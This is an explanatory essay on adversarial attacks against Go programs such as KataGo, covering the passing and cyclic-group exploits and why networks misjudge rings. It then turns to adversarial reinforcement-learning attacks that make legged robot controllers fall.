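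A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais* pointed out that KataGo's version of the Tromp-Taylor rules doesn't require it to capture dead stones in its own territory, but this applies only to territory that is completely safe. The rules remove enemy stones from an area if the opponent could not capture the surrounding group even by moving repeatedly without a reply. KataGo had not made its area that safe, and Wang and colleagues used the same modified rules in their tests. The scoring convention still matters, because under KataGo's published rules area scoring ends the game at once, while Japanese-style territory scoring adds two clean-up phases in which players can capture dead stones without losing points. Those phases would have given KataGo a chance to remove the stray stones.

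The loss was therefore valid under the stated rules, but it shows little about how KataGo fights over groups of stones. Wang and colleagues answered this objection by removing the weakness and attacking again. They changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside its own completely safe territory. The passing adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The patch barely weakened KataGo in ordinary play, since the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits.

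The patch created a new weakness. In positions called seki, whichever side moves first loses stones. The right move is to pass, but the patched program isn't allowed to. When Wang and colleagues started an adversary from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, it learned to set up these positions and consistently beat the patched program, but it lost to the original. Any new attack on the patched program therefore also had to beat the original before it could count as evidence of a weakness in KataGo itself.

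### The cyclic attack

The second attack started again from random weights and trained the adversary through a curriculum of 28 stages. The first victim was a very early version of patched KataGo without search. Later stages used stronger networks and then gave the strongest one more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move. The resulting adversary got KataGo to build a cyclic group, a closed ring of connected stones around some of the adversary's own, and then captured the whole ring. It did not use the passing trick.

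| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original KataGo | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary did as well against the original as against the patched version, so it was not exploiting the patch. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human. The last two figures are less certain because each comes from only 50 games. With 36 wins in 50, the true win rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%. To finish these games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues also ran the search on many parallel threads (1,024 at 10 million visits), which makes a program somewhat weaker than it would be with the same number of visits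 on a single thread.

Training the adversary took about 2,223 V100-days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Much of that went to running a victim that searches heavily, and the adversary played only about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. This attack took much more computation than the passing attack, but far less than training a better Go program by the usual method would.

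The adversary's games are usually lopsided. In the sample games in FAR AI's *Cyclic attack*, it beat KataGo playing with 10 million visits by margins between 89.5 and 167.5 points, and it lost two games by 127.5 and 282.5 points. It gives away most of the board to set up one capture, so it wins or loses by a lot depending on whether the capture works.

The adversary learned another strategy before the ring. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, examined games from different stages of training and found no strategy that a human could describe in the early ones. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was luring KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, surrounding it with stones that KataGo could capture at any time, and then taking the whole group. This worked well against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits of search.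 From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly used rings. It began to win consistently against KataGo with search only near 500 million steps, after it had trained against victims that searched.

### One game, move by move

FAR AI's *Game analysis* gives Pelrine's commentary on a typical game. Patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and an adversary from late in training played White with 600.

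The adversary plays poor moves from the start. By move 9 KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is over 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage. At move 20 the adversary starts building a small group in one quarter of the board, in a shape called a square four. By normal judgement the group is dead, so it looks like a waste of stones. Elsewhere the adversary plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which leaves the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects this helps later, because KataGo is then so strong in the centre that it tends to leave the adversary's moves there unanswered.

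At move 74 the adversary begins to use its "dead" stones. Over more than 100 moves it slowly surrounds KataGo's stones in the top left, and KataGo's group there grows until it loops around and connects to itself. According to Pelrine, KataGo could still have saved this ring until move 189 and won by a huge margin. Any human at KataGo's usual level would have found one of the saving moves at once, and even someone who had played for only a few months might have. KataGo plays elsewhere and loses the ring. The game goes on for another 109 moves, and the adversary wins by 83.5 points.

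In most of the adversary's wins, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses only shortly before the capture, often one move before. In other games the estimate swings. In one, the original KataGo played White with 4,096 visits. Its estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at its next turn, and back above 99% by move 254. It then went down, up and down again before the adversary captured the ring at move 273. The swings came during a ko fight, in which the two sides take turns capturing a single stone on the same spot. KataGo's search can therefore find the danger and then miss it a few moves later.

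### How much search would stop it?

The win rates in the table fall as KataGo searches more, but this isn't direct evidence that search helps KataGo judge the rings. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo didn't search, so its predictions also get worse as KataGo searches more. To remove this effect, Pelrine took ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, each at KataGo's last chance to win. Wang and colleagues tested how many visits KataGo needed to find a winning move. It found a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, and in eight with 500,000.

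Those games came from an adversary trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The final adversary, trained against victims with up to 131,072, sets deeper traps. With 10 million visits, KataGo made its decisive mistake an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the games at 1,600 visits. Because a search tree branches at every move, two extra moves can multiply the number of positions KataGo has to examine. Wang and colleagues then took five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million visits and let it search with a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five.

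More search makes KataGo harder to beat, even in practical amounts, but it isn't a complete defence. The adversary can train against a victim that searches and hide the capture further ahead. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on expensive home hardware.

The adversary's own search matters much less. It did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and searching beyond 600 didn't help and may have hurt. Ordinary Go programs keep getting stronger as they search more, so this is further evidence that the adversary doesn't win by reading more deeply than its opponent.

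The adversary plays better when it models the victim more accurately. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits. In five of those losses, it had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. They replayed those positions with the recursive search, which also simulates the victim's search. The adversary found the winning move in every position once it gave the simulated victim enough visits, which took from 10 to 100,000. Simulating 100 victim visits would add about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, far fewer than the victim's million. The adversary could therefore probably win more often than the published rates.

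### An earlier attack on an AlphaZero replica

Timbers and colleagues had already used a similar attack on a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by self-play. Like Wang and colleagues, they trained an attacker whose search draws the replica's replies from the replica's own network, and they increased the replica's search in stages. Their attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits. The exploit relied on how the replica behaves when the board is scored at the end of the game, so it resembles the passing attack more than the cyclic one.

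The replica is not public, and nobody has tested it against humans or KataGo, so its strength is hard to judge. Wang and colleagues estimated it by comparing the replica with three opponents of known strength. One comparison put the replica among the top 300 players in the world, another put it between the top 100 and just below the best human, and the third put it slightly above Lee Sedol, whom AlphaGo beat in 2016. The victim with 800 visits may therefore have been superhuman, but KataGo at 4,096 visits certainly was. Wang and colleagues also varied the victim's network and search during training, and attacked again after patching the first weakness. Without that patch, the adversary might have learned only the passing trick.

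### The adversary loses to beginners

The adversaries are weak Go players, even though the cyclic adversary can beat KataGo with 10 million visits. FAR AI's *Human games* records that Tony Wang, one of the attackers and a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the passing adversary by 253.5 and 314.5. The team also put the cyclic adversary on the online server KGS for a month, where anyone could play it. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. The KGS rank is much stronger evidence than a few games by one of the attackers.

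The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any human, and beginners beat the adversary, which is the circular pattern Wang and colleagues were looking for. The test against humans was imperfect because the adversary predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's network, which is a bad model of how they play. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, since the adversary also does badly against some other versions of KataGo.

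Partway through training, the adversary was consistently beating KataGo's strongest network, playing without search, while its win rate against a very early, weak version was falling. Pelrine's explanation is that the early network, like human beginners, plays many unnecessary defensive moves even when it is far ahead, and some of them happen to save the group under attack. The stronger network plays for points elsewhere. If he is right, the early network survives without judging the position any better.

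### Other programs and human attackers

To test whether only KataGo had this weakness, Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Both opponents searched heavily, using up to 40,000 visits per move for Leela Zero and 80,000 for ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because it predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo.

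A human attacker did much better. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that had no connection to the team and was the strongest bot available on the server. He captured a ring in the other game too, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* describes him as a strong amateur.

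He follows the adversary's plan. First he builds a small group and lures the program into surrounding it. Then he surrounds the program's ring and makes the capture certain before the program defends. He also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In his game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, the inner group was in place by move 36. By move 95, KataGo's best move was to fill the last gap in the ring, so completing the ring wasn't a mistake. KataGo's mistake was to leave the ring undefended afterwards. He had surrounded it by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save its stones.

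Pelrine also gave JBXKata005 a head start of three, five and then nine extra stones, and won each time. With nine extra stones, a top professional would win almost every game against any opponent, human or machine.

Pelrine's wins are the best evidence that the attack doesn't depend on one exact sequence of moves or on small details of KataGo's network. He couldn't see the programs' internal values, and he had no large set of games against them to learn from. Other players have since used the cyclic attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. These programs come from several separate projects, so an accident of one training run is unlikely to explain the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the attack still works against later KataGo networks that trained on such positions.

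## Why do Go programs misjudge ring-shaped groups?

A weakness that appears in several separately built programs probably comes from something they share. The open-source programs all learn by self-play, use the same kind of neural network and rely on search to catch the network's mistakes. Go programmers and researchers have blamed each of these features.

### How wrong the estimates are

Wang and colleagues measured how wrong KataGo's near-certainty of winning is over a whole game using binary cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that KataGo gave to the eventual winner. An even guess scores 0.69, and 99% confidence in the wrong player scores 4.6. They compared KataGo's games against the cyclic adversary, at 4,096 visits per move, with games KataGo played against itself. In the games that the adversary won, KataGo's error stayed above the self-play level for most of the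 game and approached it only in the last 40 to 50 moves. The adversary's own estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

KataGo's estimate of its winning chances can be badly wrong even when it hasn't misread the board. For much of such a game, it does have a winning position because one good defensive move would save the ring, but its estimate doesn't allow for the blunder to come. After the blunder, KataGo clearly does misread the board. In one of Pelrine's games against JBXKata005, the ring was beyond saving by move 189, although it still had several liberties. The bot played on until it lost the ring, and resigned at move 237.

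Search can fail to correct these estimates because it uses the same value head to score the positions at the end of each line it explores. A line reveals the danger only if it reaches the capture or the last moves before it, where the value head is usually right. Wang and colleagues examined six positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had made its losing move only three moves before the capture. With 500,000 visits, it found the right move in five of them. The sixth needed more than a million visits. In the 25 adversary wins they sampled against KataGo with 10 million visits, the losing move always came at least five moves before the capture.

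### Counting liberties round a ring

The error starts in the network, and search fails to correct it. David Wu, KataGo's creator, thinks the network learned a shortcut for judging whether a group is safe, and that the shortcut fails when the group forms a closed loop. He gave this explanation in early 2023, posting as polytope in the comments on the LessWrong essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*.

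KataGo's network is convolutional. Each layer computes new values for every point on the board from the values at that point and its immediate neighbours, so detailed information moves only one point per layer. To judge a large group, the network has to gather facts from its far ends over many layers. One simple way is to pass a running count of liberties along the stones. Each stone takes the counts that arrive from its neighbours on one side, adds its own liberties and passes the total on to the other side. If $\ell_u$ is the number of liberties next to stone $u$, the count that $u$ passes to its neighbour $v$ is

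$$m_{u \to v} = \ell_u + \sum_{w \neq v} m_{w \to u},$$

where $w$ runs over the other stones of the group next to $u$. (This assumes that each liberty touches only one stone.)

A network that counts liberties by passing totals from stone to stone, one stone per layer, gets the exact number for a group shaped like a line or a branching tree. The counts start at the tips, and each liberty reaches any given stone once. A ring has no tips, so the counts keep going round and include the same liberties again. Suppose a ring of 20 stones has 10 liberties. The clockwise count reaches 10 after 20 layers and 20 after 40 layers. The anticlockwise count does the same, so the network would count about 40 liberties, enough for the group to need no defence.

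To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones it had already included, which would use more of its capacity. Skipping this step resembles a common programming mistake, in which a program explores a graph without recording where it has been. Such a program works on trees but goes wrong on loops.

Wu argues that KataGo had little reason to learn the harder rule that large rings require. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are common, and a few network layers can take in the whole shape. Large rings that aren't already safe for another reason probably occur in less than 0.1% of games. Among top professionals, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Wu was more than 70% confident that this combination of a convolutional network and scarce data was the main reason, even if he had some details wrong.

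Wu's best evidence came from editing positions. If he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement went away. It didn't matter whether the ring's liberties lay inside or outside it. The essay's reason for doubting the theory was that KataGo solves other problems that involve inside liberties. Wu replied that this supports the theory, since KataGo solves those problems when there is no large ring and fails when there is one.

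One difficulty for the theory is that KataGo already receives liberty counts as input, from ordinary code that its developers added because Go programs sometimes misread large groups. If the network were only miscounting liberties, it would be getting wrong counts it had been given. It may instead be passing a broader estimate of safety round the ring, which could include liberties or eyes that the group might still gain. Wu's edits show that the closed shape matters, but they can't show what the network is adding up.

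### One stone changed

Wang and colleagues used similar edits to look for the error inside the network. They made pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, with a complete ring in one and a broken or unfinished ring in the other. The edits did not change the best move, the liberty counts or the fate of any group, and they changed the score by at most a point. One pair was made by hand and another came from a human's game against KataGo, and in both the ring was already lost. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards in a pair very differently. In a third pair, adapted from one of the adversary's games, the ring was safe.

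Wang and colleagues ran the network on each board without search and compared its activations layer by layer. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel has one value per point on the board. At layer 25, the two boards produced fairly similar activations. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out in all three pairs, though less strongly when the ring was safe. As a control, the researchers moved a stone in a position whose ring was already broken. Those channels did not stand out, so they don't react to every small edit.

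A comparison between versions of KataGo supports the same conclusion. Two later versions had trained on some positions with rings. On a board with a ring, the most recent one differed from the attacked version in the same layer-26 channels that changed when a ring was broken.

The channels could still be a symptom of the misjudgement rather than its cause. When Wang and colleagues compared the whole network across versions, the differences began to grow after about layer 11 and became pronounced around layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22, so the misjudgement may start before layer 26. The sign of the channels' activations also depends on whose turn it is, which would be expected if they carried an estimate of who is winning. In that case, they would differ between the two boards because the network evaluates the boards differently. One could test this directly by copying the channels'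 values from the broken-ring board into the run on the ring board and checking whether the evaluation recovers. Wang and colleagues propose the channels as a target for interventions but didn't try one.

A ring doesn't have to be closed to fool KataGo, which misjudged rings with one stone missing in some of the adversary's games. A count passed only between adjacent stones would stop at the gap, but a network that treats nearly connected stones as connected, as strong players often do, could carry the count across.

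The double counting remains a hypothesis, because no later study appears to have followed a count around a ring inside the network. Haoxing Du, who had studied the inside of Leela Zero's policy network, wrote in the comments under the LessWrong essay that she hadn't looked at this attack. She added that a group of trainees had examined a problem related to liberty counting but hadn't got very far.

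### Beyond the search horizon

In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post about attempts to defend KataGo, the writer Gwern suggested that two newer attacks might involve a different kind of failure, a horizon problem. The attacks seemed to delay the collapse by enough moves that the network did not detect it. The network might then rate the important moves so low that the search would need an enormous number of visits to find the collapse. KataGo's developer replied that one of the two was still an attack on a ring.

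Go programs also have trouble looking far enough ahead in positions without rings. In a ladder, one side chases a group that can only extend one step at a time, and the chase can run across the board for dozens of moves. Programs often misjudge where it will end, even with thousands of search visits, and KataGo relies on hand-written code that reads ladders and feeds the result to the network. Wang and colleagues also built a position that Black can win by connecting a row of separate groups, answering each White threat to cut them. The win is easy for a human but requires a long series of correct moves. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games.

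But the edited pairs are evidence against the horizon as the source of the ring error. Breaking the ring left the liberties and the best moves unchanged, so the capture is about equally far away on both boards. If distance alone caused the misjudgement, the network should misjudge both. The horizon better explains why search doesn't correct the error, since the adversary learned to set deeper traps.

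### A program without convolutions

If convolution were to blame, a vision transformer should do better, because it divides the board into patches and each layer can directly connect any two patches, however far apart. Wu wrote that he had no idea whether a transformer would have less trouble with rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* They trained a 16-layer vision transformer by KataGo's method, only on games against itself, for 563 V100-days. According to FAR AI's page *Vision transformer*, the model plays about as well as the strongest professionals at 32,768 visits per move. With 65,536 visits, it beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional. It lost its first game against Ryan Li, a 4-dan, after misplaying an opening pattern that has troubled other Go programs, and won the second, in which Li agreed to avoid that pattern.

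The transformer had the same weakness. The original cyclic adversary, which loses to beginners and had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games when its opponent used 512 visits. After roughly 400 more V100-days of training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. It built small groups inside the rings and left little open space on the board. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring at 65,536 visits, without computer help. The transformer misjudged even the fairly small rings that fit on an 11-by-11 board.

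Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution doesn't cause the weakness. Their transformer experiment shows that a program can have the weakness without convolutions, but not that architecture makes no difference. The transformer used only a few percent of KataGo's training computation, and it needs tens of thousands of visits to reach a level that KataGo passes with about 128. Its network is therefore much weaker, and a fully trained one might have learned a better rule. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem.

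Some network designs may reduce these misjudgments. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers, on the idea that rings span much of the board and so need a board-wide view. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size on a set of ring positions, but still vulnerable.

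KataGo now has transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports much stronger play with the same amount of search and fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but doesn't mention ring-shaped groups. Attacking one of these networks would be a better test of whether architecture explains the misjudgment than attacking the 563-day transformer, because the new networks are strong enough to rule out lack of training as the reason for a loss.

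The local shortcut could still explain the error, even though convolution isn't necessary for it. A transformer can compare distant stones directly, but training doesn't force it to do so in every case. If a simpler rule gives the right answer in almost every game, a transformer may learn that rule too.

### What self-play leaves out

Convolution encourages a network to judge groups by passing information from neighbour to neighbour, but the training games determine whether the resulting rule is good enough. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. An agent that only meets opponents with its own strength and way of reasoning may have little reason to explore, and can settle on a way of judging groups that works except on rings.

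Self-play may also reinforce the error when a ring does appear. If both sides overrate the ring's safety, the attacking side may not attack it, so the ring survives and the game's result trains the value head to rate such rings as safe. The same position would end in a loss against a human or an adversary that attacks the ring. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues measured how often this happens, but it would help explain why billions of training positions didn't remove the mistake.

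There is good evidence that training data matters. After KataGo's developers began starting a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from positions with rings, Wu saw the network's predictions change dramatically in many of those positions within two months, and they were still improving. Adversaries later found other rings that worked against it. The cyclic adversary's network is also evidence of this. It is convolutional and much smaller than KataGo's, but it trained on a great many rings and judges them well enough to capture them. However, it only has to judge the kinds of ring it builds, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it sometimes misjudges those too.

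Scarce data and a poorly suited architecture can also make each other worse. A commenter under the LessWrong essay imagined a network that cannot recognise rings in general but can learn to defend against them in the top left corner. When the attacker moves to the top right, the network learns to defend that corner and forgets the first. Training then cycles, as self-play does in rock-paper-scissors. An attack that keeps working in new forms could therefore result from either cause or both.

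Convolution alone no longer explains the misjudgement, and the search horizon explains the failure of search better than it explains the network's error. The explanation that best fits the evidence is that the network learned a shortcut that fails on ring-shaped groups, and that the shortcut persists because self-play games seldom test it. But the transformer experiment changed the architecture and kept self-play, so it did not test the role of self-play. An experiment that did would train KataGo's own network against a varied population of opponents, then attack it with the same amount of computation. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both recommend this kind of training for Go, but neither team tried it.

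## What does it take to topple a robust walking robot?

A simple mechanical model gives a rough estimate of how close a robot on its feet is to falling, whereas nobody can calculate how close KataGo is to losing from a given position. The model also shows why the timing of a push can matter as much as its strength.

### Losing balance, in numbers

The linear inverted pendulum model treats a robot as a single mass that moves at a constant height on top of a weightless leg. As an illustration, take a mass $m$ of 50 kg at a height $h$ of 0.5 m, on a foot that reaches $L = 0.1$ m in front of the ankle and the same distance behind it. (These are round numbers, not the measurements of a real robot.) Let $x$ be the horizontal position of the mass relative to the ankle, $v$ its speed and $F$ a horizontal push. In this example the robot can't take a step. It can only shift the point $p$ where its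 foot presses on the ground, anywhere between heel and toe. The mass accelerates away from that point:

$$\ddot{x} = w^2 (x - p) + \frac{F}{m}, \qquad w^2 = \frac{g}{h}.$$

With $g = 9.81$ m/s², $w$ is about 4.4 per second.

Position alone doesn't show whether the robot will fall, because a mass directly above the ankle may be moving too fast to stop. The capture point, $c = x + v/w$, takes both position and speed into account. *Dynamic Walking* (2020) credits the idea to Pratt and Hof, who arrived at it independently, and describes the capture point as the spot on the ground where the robot has to step to come to a complete rest. As long as it lies within the area that the feet cover, the robot can keep its balance without a step, according to *Learning Whole-body Motor Skills for Humanoids* (2020). Combining the two formulas above gives the speed at which the capture point moves:

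$$\dot{c} = w\left(c + \frac{F}{m w^2} - p\right).$$

To hold the capture point still, the foot has to press at $p = c + F/(m w^2)$, which it can do only while $|c + F/(m w^2)| \le L$.

For a robot at rest, $c = 0$. Since $m w^2$ is 981 newtons per metre, the foot can resist a steady push of up to about 98 N. Under a steady push of 120 N, the capture point passes the edge of the foot after about 0.38 s, even if the robot presses at that edge from the start. After that, the capture point keeps moving away from the foot even if the push ends. If the push ends after 0.2 s, however, the capture point has moved only about 3 cm and the robot recovers.

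If a coin toss sets the direction of the same 120 N push every 0.02 s, the pushes mostly cancel. In each 0.02 s, the push moves the capture point by 1.1 cm, and the foot can move it back by 0.9 cm. A push in the same direction as the last one moves the capture point slightly closer to the edge, while a push in the opposite direction moves it back 1 to 2 cm. About 19 pushes in a row would have to go the same way to carry it past the edge, which happens about once in 260,000 tries.

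A much weaker push is enough if it comes at the right moment. A steady 60 N push never topples a robot that starts at rest, because the foot has to press just 6 cm from the ankle. If the robot is already swaying forward, with its capture point 5 cm ahead of the ankle, the same push requires the foot to press at 11 cm, which is beyond its reach. If the robot is swaying backward, the push helps it recover. An attacker who can observe the robot and choose any sequence of pushes up to 60 N therefore shrinks the basin of attraction, so the robot is safe only while its capture point stays within 3.9 cm of the ankle, instead of 10 cm.

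The model also gives the largest sudden blow a robot can absorb without stepping, $J = m\sqrt{g/h}\,\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the distance to the edge of the support area. This is 22 N·s in the example. For Valkyrie, a 137 kg humanoid, *Learning Whole-body Motor Skills for Humanoids* calculates about 53 N·s from the front or back and 78 N·s from the side.

As *HULK* (2026) points out in a study of humanoids that push and carry loads, a robot doesn't necessarily fall when its capture point leaves its support area, because it can take a step to move that area. To topple a good walker, an attacker has to get it into a state from which the next few steps can't save it. Those states depend on how the controller chooses its steps, so the attacker has to search for them.

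### Training an attacker against a walking robot

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, ran that search on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They froze its controller and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it, as Gleave and colleagues had done in simulated wrestling. The adversary succeeds if the robot falls or its main body hits something.

Their adversaries could push the robot, change the velocity commands it gets from a user or navigation program, and falsify its estimate of its own orientation. All three attacks are based on problems that robots meet in the field. Shi and colleagues did not let the adversaries tamper with the joint sensors, because modern ones have negligible errors. The researchers kept every attack within realistic limits, since toppling a 50 kg robot with a force of 10,000 N would reveal nothing about its controller.

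The adversary chooses its network weights $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + r_t^{\text{aux}}\right)\right] - \lambda \prod_i \|\theta^i\|_\infty .$$

The term $-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}$ costs the adversary a point for every step in which the robot hasn't failed, so a quick fall scores best. A fall may be rare at the start of training, so the auxiliary reward gives hints along the way:

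$$r_t^{\text{aux}} = c_{\text{orient}}\, g_z + c_{\text{shake}}\,(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_{\text{torque}} \sum_j \text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\lim,j}} - 1\right).$$

The number $g_z$ is $-1$ when the robot is upright and rises as the robot tips over. The second term grows as the body rolls and pitches faster, and the third is nonzero only when a joint torque $\tau_j$ exceeds its limit.

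The last part of the objective is a smoothness penalty. Without it, the learned attacks jumped back and forth between their extremes, whereas real sensor errors drift. The penalty multiplies together a measure of the size of each layer's weights. For the type of network assumed, that product is an upper limit on how sharply the adversary's output can change when its input changes slightly. With the penalty, the attacks became smooth and still brought the robot down.

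### Four push tests and a learned adversary

Shi and colleagues started with a simple controller, a small walking network that has no view of the terrain. They commanded the simulated robot to walk across flat ground at 0.4 m/s. The adversary could push the body with up to 100 N forwards or backwards and up to 100 N sideways, and it could change the force at every control step.

For comparison, they ran four standard push tests with the same limits on force:

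- a constant push of random strength and direction
- a random push that changes every two seconds
- the strongest allowed push, in a random direction that changes every two seconds
- a single random impact that lasts 0.2 s

None of the four caused a fall in 1,000 trials, though that doesn't rule out rare failures. The learned adversary made the robot fall every time.

The robot survived constant pushes that would topple the pendulum in the example, probably because it could step and lean into them. The standard tests push at the same moments regardless of how the robot is moving. The adversary receives the same readings as the controller, including the position and speed of every joint, so it can adapt its pushes to the gait.

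Developers often make a controller robust by domain randomization, training it in simulation with randomly varied physics, noise and pushes. Shi and colleagues trained a similar controller with random pushes of up to 100 N that changed five times a second. It withstood stronger attacks than a controller trained without random pushes, but a new adversary limited to 100 N still made it fall. To compare the controllers' robustness on a given terrain, they gave the adversary the current force limit as an input, lowered the limit until the robot stayed up, and used the lowest limit at which it fell as the measure. That limit comes from one trained adversary, so a better attack might succeed with less force.

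Fixed tests remain common. *SafeMind* (2026), a controller for four-legged robots, had no failures in 200 episodes under each of four disturbances: 50 N pushes, a sudden loss of friction, a 300 ms loss of perception and 10 cm steps in the ground. The paper calls these "rare-event and adversarial disturbances", but nobody searched for the worst case among them. Tests of *ADP* (2026), a training method for humanoids, suddenly change the speed of the robot's body by 1.5 to 4.5 m/s in one of four directions. These are violent shoves, since a change of 3 m/s would move the capture point by 68 cm in the pendulum example. Such tests measure how hard a shove the robot can take, not whether a sequence of weak disturbances could bring it down.

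### Three degrees

The second controller that Shi and colleagues attacked had a much better record and seldom fails in the field. It has a memory and uses scans of the ground's height around the robot. Team CERBERUS had used it in a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in underground environments, which the team won.

The adversary had tighter limits against this controller. It could change the velocity commands by up to 0.5 m/s forwards or sideways and 0.5 rad/s in turning, and the orientation estimate by up to 3° in roll, pitch and yaw. In simulation it could also push the feet with up to 15 N, to imitate stumbling and slipping. Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum in 0.02 s, so it took at least 0.2 s to grow from zero to its maximum.

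Shi and colleagues wanted to repeat the attack on a real robot, but they couldn't reproduce the forces accurately there, so they trained an adversary that used only commands and orientation errors. It made the robot fall on flat ground in simulation, and the real robot lost its balance in the same way. (They stopped the hardware runs just before the robot hit the ground, to avoid damage.) They then scaled the orientation errors down to find the smallest that worked. In both simulation and hardware, the robot fell with errors of up to 3° and stayed up with errors of up to 2°.

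A learned attacker can exploit simulator faults that don't exist in the real world, but simulation and hardware agreed here, so this attack evidently didn't depend on one. Shi and colleagues don't report how many times they ran it on the real robot, so we know that the attack can make the robot fall but not how often. The 2° result also comes from a scaled-down copy of the 3° attack, and an adversary trained with a 2° limit might have found a different sequence that works.

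To check whether an error of 3° is realistic, they compared the robot's orientation estimate with motion-capture measurements while it walked on flat ground indoors. The largest errors were almost 3°, and such errors tend to grow on slippery or uneven ground, so they conclude that the risk of such a failure in operation is not negligible. The comparison supports the size of the error they allowed, but it doesn't show how often natural errors would follow a harmful sequence while the commands also changed in a harmful way. That combination is probably very rare for a controller that seldom fails in the field.

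### Any two, but no single one

Shi and colleagues trained separate adversaries for each type of attack (false commands, orientation errors and pushes) and for every combination. Within the limits they had set, no single type made the DARPA controller fall, but every combination did.

Having two types of attack helped the adversary in this case, even though the larger search space could have slowed or prevented learning. A longer search might still have found a way to topple the robot with one type alone.

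Shi and colleagues don't trace how two attacks combine, but the pendulum suggests one way. At a height of 0.5 m, a 3° error in orientation shifts the estimated position of the mass relative to the foot by about 2.6 cm, a quarter of the foot's reach in the example. A sudden sideways command also uses up part of the margin, because it sets the body moving. Each would be harmless alone, but together they could cause a fall, as the sway and the 60 N push did.

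A developer who tests pushes, sensor errors and difficult commands one at a time could therefore pass the DARPA controller on all three and miss the failures that occur when they are combined. Shi and colleagues note that when well-developed controllers fail in the field, it is also often because several things go wrong at once.

### What to reward the attacker for

The obvious way to attack a walking robot is to treat the contest as zero-sum and reward the adversary with the negative of the controller's training reward. Shi and colleagues tried this, and also removed parts of their own reward one at a time.

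| Adversary's reward | Training iterations before it settled | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
| Negative of the walking reward | 320 | No |
| No penalty while the robot stays up | 280 | No |
| No terms for tilt and shaking | 650 | Yes |
| No term for torque | 720 | Yes |

The plain zero-sum reward failed because falling is only a small part of a walking controller's training reward, which also covers how accurately the robot follows commands, how high it lifts its feet and how much torque it uses. After a fall, the robot receives no further rewards or penalties. If it staggers on with strained joints, it keeps receiving penalties, and under a zero-sum reward each penalty is a gain for the adversary. The adversary therefore learned to make the robot walk badly instead of making it fall.

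Removing the adversary's penalty for leaving the robot standing probably failed for a related reason. The remaining terms reward the adversary for tilting and shaking the robot, and a fall ends those rewards. The adversary still succeeded without the tilt and shaking terms or without the torque term, but training then took about three times as long.

If a zero-sum adversary fails to make a robot fall, that proves little about whether the robot is robust. The search for attacks is limited, and in this case the adversary's goal also differed slightly from the tester's.

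### Can people find the falls?

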